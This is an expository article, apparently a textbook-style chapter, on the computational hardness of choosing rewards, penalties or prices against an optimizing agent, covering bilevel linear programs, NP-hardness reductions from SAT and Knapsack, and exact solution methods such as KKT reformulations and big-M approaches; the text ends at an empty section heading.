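# Computational hardness of designing rewards and penalties against an optimizing agent

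## The design problem and what computational hardness means

A city setting road tolls, a regulator setting fines and an engineer writing the reward function for a learning system all face the same kind of problem. A designer chooses a scheme of rewards or penalties, and an agent sees the scheme and then does whatever is best for itself. The designer cares about what the agent does but can influence it only through the scheme, so the designer has to predict how the agent would respond to each possible scheme.

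Mathematicians call this kind of problem a bilevel program, an optimization problem in which one of the constraints requires some of the variables to solve another optimization problem. The optimization literature calls the designer the leader and the agent the follower, and economists often call the designer the principal. The idea goes back to 1934, when the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a large company that anticipates the reaction of a smaller rival. Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, offers three ways to read such a problem. It can be a game between unequal players, a sequence of moves, or the designer's problem alone, in which the agent's optimization is the designer's model of how the agent will react. The last reading suits questions of computational hardness because it treats the whole problem as one the designer has to solve. The designer may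 be unable to work out which penalties to set even when it knows exactly what the agent wants.

### The two-level formula

In symbols, the designer solves

$$\max_{p \in P}\ d(y^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^* \in \underset{y \in Y}{\arg\max}\ \bigl[\, r(y) - p(y) \,\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the set of responses $y$ open to the agent. The agent's reward from $y$ before any penalty is $r(y)$, and $p(y)$ is the penalty that the designer attaches to $y$; a negative penalty is a bonus. $P$ is the set of penalty schemes available to the designer, which may exclude schemes that cost too much or need information the designer lacks. "Arg max" is the set of responses that maximize the expression in brackets, so $y^*$ is a best response, meaning a behaviour that gives the agent the most under the chosen penalties. The value of that behaviour to the designer is $d(y^*)$. If penalties cost the designer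 something, the objective also includes the term $-c(p)$.

The penalty $p$ appears only in the agent's problem, so a change in $p$ that doesn't alter the agent's choice gains the designer nothing. A tiny further change, however, can lead the agent to make a very different choice.

### Three routes

Suppose the agent can take one of three routes, A, B or C. The agent values them at 10, 9 and 6. The designer values them at −5, −4 and +3, perhaps because A and B run past a school.

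| Route | Agent's reward | Designer's value | Agent's net reward, 2 on A | Agent's net reward, 4.5 on A and 3.5 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| B | 9 | −4 | 9 | 5.5 |
| C | 6 | +3 | 6 | 6 |

With no penalty, the agent takes A. A penalty of 2 on A alone moves the agent to B, which is nearly as bad for the designer, and a penalty of a million would do the same. To move the agent to C, the designer must penalize A by more than 4 and B by more than 3.

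When the responses fit on a list, the designer can use a simple general method. She picks a target response, calculates how much each better response beats it by, and penalises each of those by slightly more than that amount. Making C the target requires total penalties of a little over 4 + 3 = 7, making B the target requires a little over 1, and making A the target requires none. The designer repeats this for every possible target and compares the results. For a thousand responses, this takes about a million subtractions, which any computer can do easily.

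The method fails when there are too many responses to list. In a city, fifty junctions in a row with two exits each already give $2^{50}$ routes, more than a quadrillion. The designer also cannot price each route separately, because tolls are charged on roads. One toll therefore affects many routes, including some that the designer wants the agent to take.

A restriction of this kind can change the answer even with three routes. If the cameras cannot distinguish A from B, the designer has to penalize both by more than 4. If they cannot distinguish B from C, every penalty on B also applies to C, so B stays 3 ahead of C and no penalty can get the agent to take C.

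### Agents that act step by step

The standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ (the junctions, say), a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ (the exits), transition probabilities $\mathcal{T}$ and rewards $\mathcal{R}$. This notation follows *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which takes it from reinforcement learning. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ specifies which action to take in each state.

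Policies now play the part that routes played before. If the designer attaches a penalty $p(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$, the agent looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\,\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \bigl(\mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t) - p(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

the expected sum of discounted rewards net of penalties, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Twenty states with three actions each give $3^{20}$ policies, about 3.5 billion. The agent has no need to list them, since linear programming finds a best policy efficiently. So the agent's side of the problem is easy, and if the designer's side turns out to be hard, the cause must lie elsewhere, for instance in limits on the penalties such as a budget.

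Garrido-Merchán separates planning, where the model is known and the task is to compute a solution, from learning, where the solver has to find out about the model by sampling. A hardness theorem about planning is more sobering because more data would not help the designer.

### Ties

If the designer puts exactly 4 on A and exactly 3 on B, all three routes give the agent a net 6, and the formula does not determine which one it takes. In the optimistic version of the problem, the agent then picks the route best for the designer, here C, worth +3. In the pessimistic version, it picks the route worst for the designer, here A, worth −5.

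The choice of version also decides whether a lowest-cost penalty exists. Under the optimistic convention, the minimum total cost of reaching C is 7. Under the pessimistic one, any total above 7 can be enough but 7 itself is not, so there is no minimum. Salas gives an example in which the designer chooses a single number $x$ to minimize $|x| + y$, and the agent then chooses $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $-xy$. The agent chooses $y = 0$ if $x$ is negative and $y = 1$ if $x$ is positive, and is indifferent if $x = 0$. The optimistic designer sets $x = 0$, at a cost of 0. For the pessimistic designer, $x = 0$ has a cost of 1, while a negative $x$ has a cost of $|x|$, which can be made as close to 0 as desired but never equal to it, so no choice is best.

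A common fix is to require that C beat the other routes by at least some fixed $\varepsilon$, which brings the smallest total to $7 + 2\varepsilon$. Still, a designer who wants a guarantee should assume the pessimistic version, while the theory usually assumes the optimistic one. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, work mainly with the optimistic version and note where their results carry over to the pessimistic one.

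### Four questions about penalties

Fix a threshold $t$ and call a penalty adequate if the agent's best response under it is worth at least $t$ to the designer. In the route example, with $t = 0$, an adequate penalty is one that gets the agent onto C. Four questions are easy to run together here:

- Does an adequate penalty exist at all among the schemes in $P$?
- How hard is it to find one?
- Given a particular penalty, how hard is it to check that it is adequate?
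- How hard is it to find the cheapest one?

These questions can have different answers. If the designer may fine any response by any amount, an adequate penalty exists whenever the agent has some acceptable response, and it is easy to find because the designer can put a large enough fine on every other response. Finding the cheapest adequate penalty may still be very hard. With the cameras that confuse B and C, no adequate penalty exists, so more computing power would not help.

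How hard it is to check a penalty depends on the agent, because the designer has to add the penalty to the agent's problem and solve it. For a driver looking for the cheapest path through a road network, this takes a fraction of a second. For an agent that has to schedule a factory, it may be as hard as anything else the designer does. Checking that a penalty is adequate is much easier than checking that it is the cheapest adequate one, which is a claim about every other penalty in $P$.

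### Polynomial time, P and NP

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how running time grows with the input size $n$, the number of digits needed to write the problem down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. An exponential running time, such as $2^n$, grows much faster. At $n = 100$ and a billion steps per second, $n^2$ steps take a hundred-thousandth of a second, while $2^n$ steps take about 40 trillion years.

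Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, so we replace the problem of finding the designer's best value with a decision version: can the designer reach at least $t$? Little is lost, because a few such questions are enough to find the best value. If the possible values are whole numbers from 0 to a million, twenty questions suffice, each halving the remaining range.

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of those whose yes-answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300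 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all groups of 300, yet anyone with access to the friendship lists could confirm a proposed group quickly. The question of whether an adequate penalty exists is often of this type. When the agent's own problem is easy, the designer can check a proposed penalty by computing the agent's response to it and the resulting value.

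The standard example of an NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a logical formula in variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment makes the whole formula true. Take

$$(x \text{ or } y) \text{ and } (\text{not } x \text{ or } z) \text{ and } (\text{not } y \text{ or not } z).$$

Setting $x$ and $z$ true and $y$ false works. Three variables have only eight assignments, but $n$ variables have $2^n$. The version in which every bracket holds three variables or negated variables is called 3-SAT.

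Knapsack is the other problem that many hardness proofs start from. Given items that each have a weight and a value, the problem is to decide whether some selection reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and there are three items, one with weight 6 and value 10 and two with weight 5 and value 8 each. Taking the item with the most value per unit of weight first leaves no room for either of the others, so the total value is 10. The two lighter items fit together and have a total value of 16. A designer with a limited budget for penalties faces similar trade-offs.

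### Reductions

To show that a problem is hard, researchers translate a known hard problem into it. The translation is called a reduction if it runs in polynomial time and preserves yes and no answers. A simple example is the reduction from Subset Sum to Knapsack. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to exactly $T$. Each number becomes an item whose weight and value both equal that number, and the weight limit and target value are both set to $T$. A selection that weighs at most $T$ and is worth at least $T$ must sum to exactly $T$, so any fast algorithm for Knapsack would also solve Subset Sum.

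To show that the designer's problem is hard, one has to translate SAT into it. This means building, for every formula, a designer and an agent such that the designer can reach the threshold exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Translating the designer's problem into SAT would show only that a good SAT solver can help the designer.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT and Knapsack are both NP-complete.

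### Harder classes

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. Deciding whether a penalty is the best available is such a problem when the agent's problem is easy, because a better penalty proves that the answer is no. A "yes" has no obvious short proof. Sugishita and Carvalho study a very restricted bilevel program in which everything is linear and the designer controls a single number. Deciding whether a threshold is reachable in this program is NP-complete, and deciding whether a proposed solution is optimal is coNP-complete. But an algorithm can find a locally optimal solution, one that no small change improves, in polynomial time.

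If the agent's own problem is hard, the designer's question may fall outside NP altogether. Written out in full, in the optimistic version, it becomes: is there a penalty $p$ and a response $y_0$ with $d(y_0) \ge t$, such that for every response $y$,

$$r(y) - p(y) \le r(y_0) - p(y_0)\,?$$

When the agent's problem is easy, an algorithm can compute the agent's best response instead of checking every possible reply. When it is hard, the design problem keeps the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, a checkable condition holds?" Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Such a problem is likely to be harder than SAT, because knowing the proposed penalty is no longer enough to check efficiently that it works.

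PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes P, NP, coNP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems about games in which moves and replies alternate many times are often in PSPACE, because a program can explore one line of play, erase it and reuse the memory for the next. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class.

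### Settling for nearly the best

Knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems to solve in practice. Filling in a table with one row per item and one column per possible total weight solves it exactly, in about $n \times W$ steps for $n$ items and weight limit $W$. This is not polynomial time, because the number of columns grows exponentially with the number of digits in $W$. A fifty-digit limit, for example, needs about $10^{50}$ columns. But the method is fast when the numbers are small.

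That suggests approximating the optimum by rounding each value down to a multiple of $\varepsilon v_{\max}/n$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest single value and $\varepsilon$ is the error the user will accept. Each item loses less than $\varepsilon v_{\max}/n$, so a whole selection loses at most $\varepsilon v_{\max}$. The best selection is worth at least $v_{\max}$, provided each item fits on its own, so the relative loss is at most $\varepsilon$. Filling in a table over the rounded values takes about $n^3/\varepsilon$ steps, or around a hundred million for a hundred items and an error of 1 per cent. An algorithm that can get as close to the optimum as the user asks, but takes longer as the allowed error shrinks, is called an approximation scheme. Some schemes are far less practical. One that needs $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps would take $10^{20}$ for the same hundred items at an error of 10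 per cent.

For many other optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the optimum than semidefinite programming, a standard technique, does. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, this follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026.

An approximation scheme for the designer's problem also has to guarantee a nearly optimal result, because a nearly correct penalty can still lead to a bad one. In the route example, suppose the designer puts a penalty of 3.5 on B and 3.9 on A, where A needed a little over 4. The penalty on A is only a few per cent too small, but A is now worth 6.1 to the agent and C is worth 6. The agent therefore chooses A, and the designer gets −5 instead of the +3 that was available.

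### P versus NP in late 2026

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem in NP, in coNP and at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would have such an algorithm, but PSPACE-hard problems might still not have one.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, but most computer scientists believe that the two differ, as Basu and Sabin report. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives modest reasons for this belief: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for SAT and failed, and such an algorithm would also give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Experts disagree more about when a proof might come. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, does not expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put his confidence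 that the classes differ at 96 per cent, up one percentage point after Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the question. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now felt a proof was "not far".

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, has been refuted. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states it, the hypothesis was that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof in late October 2026 that this is false, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which is a little slower than $n$ but still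 far faster than polynomial time would allow. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their justification, but proofs of NP-hardness never relied on it and remain valid.

Nothing changes in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could ever store. There is a similar theoretical advance for Subset Sum. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an algorithm that takes about $2^{0.49n}$ steps, while the classic method of splitting the list in half takes about $2^{0.5n}$.

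For a designer with an actual problem to solve, what matters most is that these results describe the worst case. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best penalties in every instance of an NP-hard design problem, but setting the best tolls for a particular city may or may not be hard. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or that the two could differ while existing solvers still work well on the cases people care about.

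## Why bilevel linear programs are NP-hard

A linear program is the problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints, and solvers routinely handle programs with millions of variables. A bilevel linear program combines two of them, one for the designer and one for the agent. Each is easy to solve separately, but the combined problem is NP-hard, even when the designer controls only one number.

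### The bilevel linear program

The designer chooses a vector $x$ and the agent responds with a vector $y$:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\ c^\top x + d^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax + By \le a, \quad y \in \underset{y'}{\arg\max}\ \{\, f^\top y' : Cx + Dy' \le b \,\}.$$

In this form, $x$ changes the limits on the agent's choices, as a quota or a ration does. The inequalities $Ax + By \le a$ are the designer's requirements. The agent ignores them, so the designer has to pick an $x$ for which the agent's best response meets them.

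Schmidt (2026), in *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, uses an example with one variable on each side. The designer wants to minimize the cost $x + 6y$ and requires $5y \le x + 12.5$. The agent maximizes $y$ subject to

$$y \le 2x, \qquad y \le 6 - x, \qquad y \ge \tfrac{x-3}{6}, \qquad y \ge 1 - \tfrac{x}{3}.$$

The agent's best response is the smaller of $2x$ and $6 - x$, which rises until $x = 2$ and then falls. The designer's requirement rules out values of $x$ between about 1.39 and 2.92, including the peak, and leaves two separate line segments. The best point is the left end of the first segment, where $x = 3/7$, $y = 6/7$ and the cost is about 5.57. On the second segment the cost falls steadily to 8.14 at the right end, so a designer who starts on that segment and improves $x$ in small steps gets stuck at 8.14. A designer who ignored the agent's preferences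 would choose $x = 3$ and $y = 0$, at a cost of 3, but at $x = 3$ the agent chooses $y = 3$, and the cost is 21.

Another of Schmidt's examples shows that imposing a constraint on the designer is different from imposing it on the agent. The designer minimizes $x$ subject to $x \ge 0$ and $y \ge 0.5x + 1$, while the agent picks the smallest $y$ with $y \ge 2x - 2$ and $y \ge 0.5$. The designer's best choice is $x = 2$, and the agent responds with $y = 2$. The designer's constraints already imply $y \ge 1$, but raising the agent's lower bound from 0.5 to 1 still reduces the designer's optimum from 2 to 0, because the agent then chooses $y = 1$ at $x = 0$, which satisfies the designer's constraints.

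### A feasible set made of many pieces

For a given $x$, linear programming duality provides a test of whether $y$ is a best response. It is one exactly when $y$ satisfies the agent's constraints and there are multipliers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m \ge 0$, one for each constraint, with

$$D^\top \lambda = f \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_i\,(b - Cx - Dy)_i = 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how much the agent would gain from a small loosening of constraint $i$. The last condition makes $\lambda_i$ zero for any constraint that has slack.

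The designer's choice $x$ does not appear in $D^\top\lambda = f$, so we can list the sets of constraints that can have nonzero multipliers without knowing $x$. For each set, the pairs $(x, y)$ that satisfy every constraint, and satisfy those in the set with equality, form a polyhedron. In every such pair, $y$ is a best response to $x$. The designer's feasible set is the union of these polyhedra. In Schmidt's first example there are two, one where $y = 2x$ and one where $y = 6 - x$.

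Within one polyhedron the designer's problem is an ordinary linear program, so she can solve one for each polyhedron and keep the best result. With 10 agent constraints this takes at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ linear programs, but with 100 it could take $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$. The method runs in polynomial time if either the number of agent constraints or the number $n$ of agent variables is fixed. Fixing $n$ is enough because the agent never needs more than $n$ nonzero multipliers. With 100 constraints and three agent variables, fewer than 170,000 sets of constraints need checking.

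Schmidt shows that if the region where all the constraints hold is bounded and the problem has a solution, some optimal solution lies at a corner of the region. Let the agent's shortfall at $(x, y)$ be the best value available to the agent at $x$ minus the value $f^\top y$ it gets. The shortfall is concave, never negative, and zero exactly at best responses. Any optimal pair is a weighted average of corners. Since the shortfall is zero at the optimal pair, it must also be zero at every corner with positive weight in the average. These corners are therefore all best responses, and at least one is as good for the designer as the optimal pair. The designer can therefore find an optimal solution by checking a finite number of corners, though there are usually exponentially many.

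### Encoding a logical formula

An ordinary linear program cannot force a variable to be either 0 or 1. If it allows both values, with everything else the same, it also allows everything in between. An agent can supply the missing restriction. Let the designer choose $x$ between 0 and 1, and let the agent maximize $y$ subject to

$$y \le x \quad \text{and} \quad y \le 1 - x.$$

The agent chooses $y = \min(x, 1 - x)$, which is zero only if $x$ is 0 or 1. This is like a designer dividing one unit between two materials for a workshop that needs equal amounts of both. The designer can stop production only by giving the whole unit in one material. Schmidt traces this technique to a 1997 paper by Audet and colleagues.

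With one copy of the device for each logical variable, the designer's problem can express satisfiability. Take the formula from the previous section, with its variables renamed:

$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_3) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_2 \text{ or not } x_3).$$

Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, each bracket becomes a linear constraint on the designer:

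$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 1, \qquad (1 - x_1) + x_3 \ge 1, \qquad (1 - x_2) + (1 - x_3) \ge 1.$$

The agent maximizes $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$ subject to $y_i \le x_i$ and $y_i \le 1 - x_i$, and the designer wants to minimize this sum. If the designer sets every $x_i$ to one half, all three constraints hold, but the agent gets 1.5. If she sets $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, the constraints also hold and the agent gets 0. In general, the designer can keep the agent's maximum at 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

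Formulas with two literals per clause can be solved in polynomial time, so the hardness proof needs 3-SAT, but the construction is the same. Suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula, and round each $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause is then false, so each of its literals had a value of at most one half before rounding. Each of these values equals the agent's corresponding $y_i$, and the clause's constraint makes them add up to at least 1. The agent therefore gets at least 1, whereas it gets 0 under a satisfying assignment, so even a rough approximation of the designer's optimum would settle whether the formula is satisfiable.

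The agent's problem in this construction is trivial, since it only takes the smaller of two numbers for each $i$. Its best response is unique, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide and both are hard. The difficulty is that the designer must choose among $2^n$ combinations of extreme settings.

### What the successive proofs added

Jeroslow gave the first proof that bilevel linear programming is NP-hard in 1985. Ben-Ayed and Blair published a different proof, based on Knapsack, in 1990. In Salas's version, the designer fills a knapsack with items whose weight equals their value, and chooses the fraction $x_i$ of each item to pack. The agent sets $y_i = \min(x_i, 1 - x_i)$, and the designer incurs a penalty of $M$ per unit of $y_i$. Suppose there are two items, of sizes 6 and 5, and the limit is 10. The best whole selection is worth 6. Taking five sixths of the first item and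 all of the second is worth 10 before a penalty of $M/6$. Salas proves that any $M$ above the square of the largest item's size makes whole selections best. In this example, $M = 37$ is large enough, and it reduces the value of the fractional selection to about 3.8.

Knapsack is easy when its numbers are small, so a proof from Knapsack leaves open whether bilevel linear programs with small numbers are easy too. In 1992, Hansen, Jaumard and Savard used a reduction from a graph problem to show that bilevel linear programs are strongly NP-hard, meaning hard even when all the numbers in them are small. Sugishita and Carvalho also credit them with the proof for the min-max case, where the designer minimizes exactly what the agent maximizes. Schmidt credits the min-max result to Marcotte and Savard, whose 2005 proof from 3-SAT he considers the easiest.

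Vicente, Savard and Júdice showed in 1994 that even checking whether a given point is locally optimal is NP-hard. A designer may therefore have no efficient way to confirm that no small change would improve her scheme, even if none of the small changes she has tried helped. However, Deng showed in 1998 that bilevel linear programs can be solved in polynomial time when the number of agent variables is fixed.

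For decades nobody had published a proof that the decision version belongs to NP. Deng had asserted something slightly weaker but cited only an untitled manuscript. Buchheim (2023) proved membership in NP in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*. His certificate for a "yes" is a basis of the agent's problem, a list of the variables that determine an optimal response. Given the basis, an algorithm only has to decide whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, which takes polynomial time. The pessimistic version also belongs to NP, but its certificate needs further bases to show that every best response is good enough. Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*, gave a second proof for bilevel linear programs using robust optimization, which plans for the worst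 case of uncertain data. Restricting the variables to whole numbers can raise the problem's complexity to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*.

### One designer variable is enough

The problem is easy when the agent has only a few variables, but Sugishita and Carvalho proved that it remains NP-hard even when the designer has only one. Ketkov and Prokopyev proved this independently.

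The designer sets one number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the agent's linear program extracts $n$ yes-or-no values from its digits in base 3. Start with $u_1 = \theta$ and repeat the following two steps for each digit:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u_i < 1/3, \\ 3u_i - 1 & \text{if } 1/3 \le u_i < 2/3, \\ 1 & \text{if } u_i \ge 2/3, \end{cases} \qquad\qquad u_{i+1} = 3u_i - 2w_i.$$

Multiplying by 3 moves every base-3 digit one place to the left, and subtracting $2w_i$ removes the leading digit if it was a 0 or a 2. A 0 stands for "no" and a 2 for "yes". To encode the satisfying assignment above (yes, no, yes), the designer sets $\theta = 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27 = 20/27$. Then $u_1 = 20/27$ is above 2/3, so $w_1 = 1$. This gives $u_2 = 60/27 - 2 = 2/9$, which is below 1/3, so $w_2 = 0$. Then $u_3 = 2/3$ and $w_3 = 1$.

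Base 3 is needed because the agent's response in this construction has to change continuously with $\theta$. In base 2 the first digit would have to jump from 0 to 1 at one half, whereas in base 3 $w_i$ can rise from 0 to 1 over the middle third.

A linear program can carry out these steps by minimizing two extra variables for each digit, $s_i$ and $t_i$, subject to

$$s_i \ge \tfrac{3}{2}u_i - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad t_i \ge \tfrac{3}{2}u_i - 1, \qquad s_i, t_i \ge 0,$$

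and setting $w_i = 2(s_i - t_i)$. For $u_1 = 20/27$ the smallest possible values are $s_1 = 11/18$ and $t_1 = 2/18$, which give $w_1 = 1$ as required. The agent might still gain by misreading an early digit, because a larger $w_1$ makes $u_2$ smaller and so lowers the later costs. To prevent this, Sugishita and Carvalho give each digit's costs a weight $N$ times that of the next digit. They show that a single value of $N$, with polynomially many digits, works for every $\theta$. A chain of auxiliary variables, each half the one before, can then replace the huge weights with small coefficients.

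The reduction must still evaluate the formula and rule out values of $\theta$ that give a fractional $w_i$. Linear inequalities compute a number $z$ that, when $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are whole, is 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 if they do not. The designer maximizes $z$ minus a large penalty for fractional values, so the optimum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if not. The penalty works because all the variables lie between 0 and 1. Sugishita and Carvalho give an example with unbounded variables in which no penalty is large enough.

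The construction requires the designer to set $\theta$ very precisely, to about 48 decimal places for a formula with 100 variables. A designer limited to three decimal places has only 1,001 settings to try, and can quickly find the best of them by computing the agent's response to each. That setting may still be far worse than the optimum over all real numbers. With ten variables like $\theta$, there would be about $10^{30}$ combinations to try.

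### Setting a single price

Tolls and fines change what the agent's options are worth without changing which options are available. Sugishita and Carvalho extend their result to this case by having the agent solve the dual of the digit-reading program. Duality moves $\theta$ from the constraints to the objective, where it becomes the price of a single activity.

Some of the agent's variables now switch between two values as $u_i$ crosses 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The switch at 1/2 provides the yes-or-no value. The switches at 1/3 and 2/3 disagree when $u_i$ is in the middle third, and the designer's objective penalizes this disagreement. The optimum is again 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if not. Finding the best price between 0 and 1 for one activity is therefore NP-hard, even though the agent solves a linear program that the designer knows completely. The pessimistic version is also NP-hard.

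In the best-known pricing model, which Schmidt takes from a 1998 paper by Labbé and colleagues, the designer sets prices $x$ to maximize revenue. The agent chooses levels $y_1$ of the activities that the designer prices and levels $y_2$ of other activities, such as driving on free roads or buying from a competitor. The agent minimizes its total cost, including the payment $x^\top y_1$ to the designer. The model usually assumes that the agent can manage without the activities that the designer prices, since otherwise the designer could raise some prices without limit.

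Pricing a road network is much easier when there are few tolls. Suppose a driver's cheapest route over the only tolled road costs 22 before the toll, and the cheapest free route costs 30. The driver pays any toll up to 8 and takes the free route if the toll is higher. Each driver has one such threshold, so the designer can try them all. Bui, Carvalho and Neto proved in 2024 that network pricing can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of tolls. In a general linear program, the level of the priced activity can take exponentially many values as its price rises, because the agent may keep adjusting its other activities. The difficulty therefore depends on the structure of the agent's choices as well as the number of prices.

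### Finding a local optimum

With one designer variable $\theta$, a local optimum is easy to find. Let $\psi(\theta)$ be the designer's cost under the agent's best response. This function is continuous and piecewise linear over the interval of feasible $\theta$, possibly with exponentially many pieces. Computing its value and its slope on either side of a given point requires solving only a few linear programs.

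Sugishita and Carvalho's algorithm first checks the two ends of the interval. If neither is a local minimum, the cost falls as $\theta$ moves inward from either end, so one must lie between them. The algorithm then repeatedly checks the midpoint and keeps a half in which the cost still falls inward from both ends. The kinks of $\psi$ are fractions with a bounded number of digits, so after polynomially many halvings only one candidate fits in the interval, and a standard method for approximating fractions recovers it exactly.

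This works only because a single variable can move in only two directions. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee a good result. In the hardness construction, a locally optimal scheme may be worth 0 when the global optimum is worth 1.

### How exact solvers work

Most exact methods replace the agent's linear program with its optimality conditions, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The designer then chooses $x$, $y$ and the multipliers $\lambda$ together in a single problem, which is linear except for the constraints $\lambda_i\,(b - Cx - Dy)_i = 0$. Standard nonlinear solvers are poorly suited to this problem because, as Schmidt points out, the regularity conditions they rely on fail at every feasible point.

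Each product is zero exactly when the multiplier is zero or the constraint holds with equality, and both conditions are linear. Branch and bound first drops the requirement that the products be zero and solves the remaining linear program. If the solution makes a product nonzero, the algorithm splits the problem into two branches and imposes one of the two conditions in each. It discards any branch that has no solution or whose best possible value is no better than that of a solution already found.

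On Schmidt's first example the search is short:

1. Without the products, the solution is $x = 3$, $y = 0$, at a cost of 3, which is not a best response.
2. Imposing $y = 2x$ gives $x = 3/7$ and a cost of 5.57. This is a best response, so it becomes the solution to beat.
3. Setting the multiplier of $y \le 2x$ to zero gives a cost of 3 again, so this branch has to split on $y \le 6 - x$.
4. Imposing $y = 6 - x$ gives a cost of 8.14, which is worse than 5.57. Setting that multiplier to zero as well leaves no valid multipliers.

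The search ends with 5.57 as the proven optimum. With $m$ agent constraints, the tree can have $2^m$ leaves, and the method is fast only when it can discard most of them early.

Another option is to convert the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, one in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a commercial solver. Fortuny-Amat and McCarl proposed this in 1981. For each agent constraint, they add a variable $z_i$ that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant $M$:

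$$\lambda_i \le M(1 - z_i), \qquad (b - Cx - Dy)_i \le M z_i.$$

If $z_i = 1$, the multiplier must be zero, and if $z_i = 0$, the constraint must hold with equality. Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, call this by far the most common procedure in power systems research.

The constant $M$ must be neither too small nor too large. In Schmidt's example, $M = 10$ preserves the optimum, but limiting the multipliers to 0.5 forces both $y = 2x$ and $y = 6 - x$ to hold, so $x = 2$ and $y = 4$. That point violates the designer's requirement, so the solver finds no feasible solution. A very large $M$ causes numerical errors. If a solver accepts $z_i = 0.999999$ as equal to 1, then with $M = 10^9$ a multiplier that should be zero can be as large as 1,000. Pineda and Morales showed that a common trial-and-error method for choosing $M$ can give wrong answers.

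Checking a proposed constant $M$ is itself hard. In *There's No Free Lunch*, Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019) studied two conditions that would each guarantee a correct $M$. The first is that $M$ cuts off no corner of the set of possible multipliers. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can check this unless P = NP. The second is that $M$ cuts off no optimal multipliers for any choice by the designer, and checking this is as hard as solving the bilevel problem itself. They concluded that there was no hope of computing a correct $M$ efficiently either.

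Buchheim pointed out that this last step does not follow, because some correct value may be easy to compute even if testing an arbitrary one is hard. He gave a formula for such a value, but the results are enormous. For an agent with ten equality constraints, whose coefficients are at most 2 in the constraints and at most 1 in the objective, his bound on the multiplier conditions is about 37 billion. The formula settles the theoretical question, but a constant that large is of little use to a solver that works with rounded numbers. Branching directly on the products avoids the constant, though Salas reports that neither method is clearly better.

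### What solvers can handle

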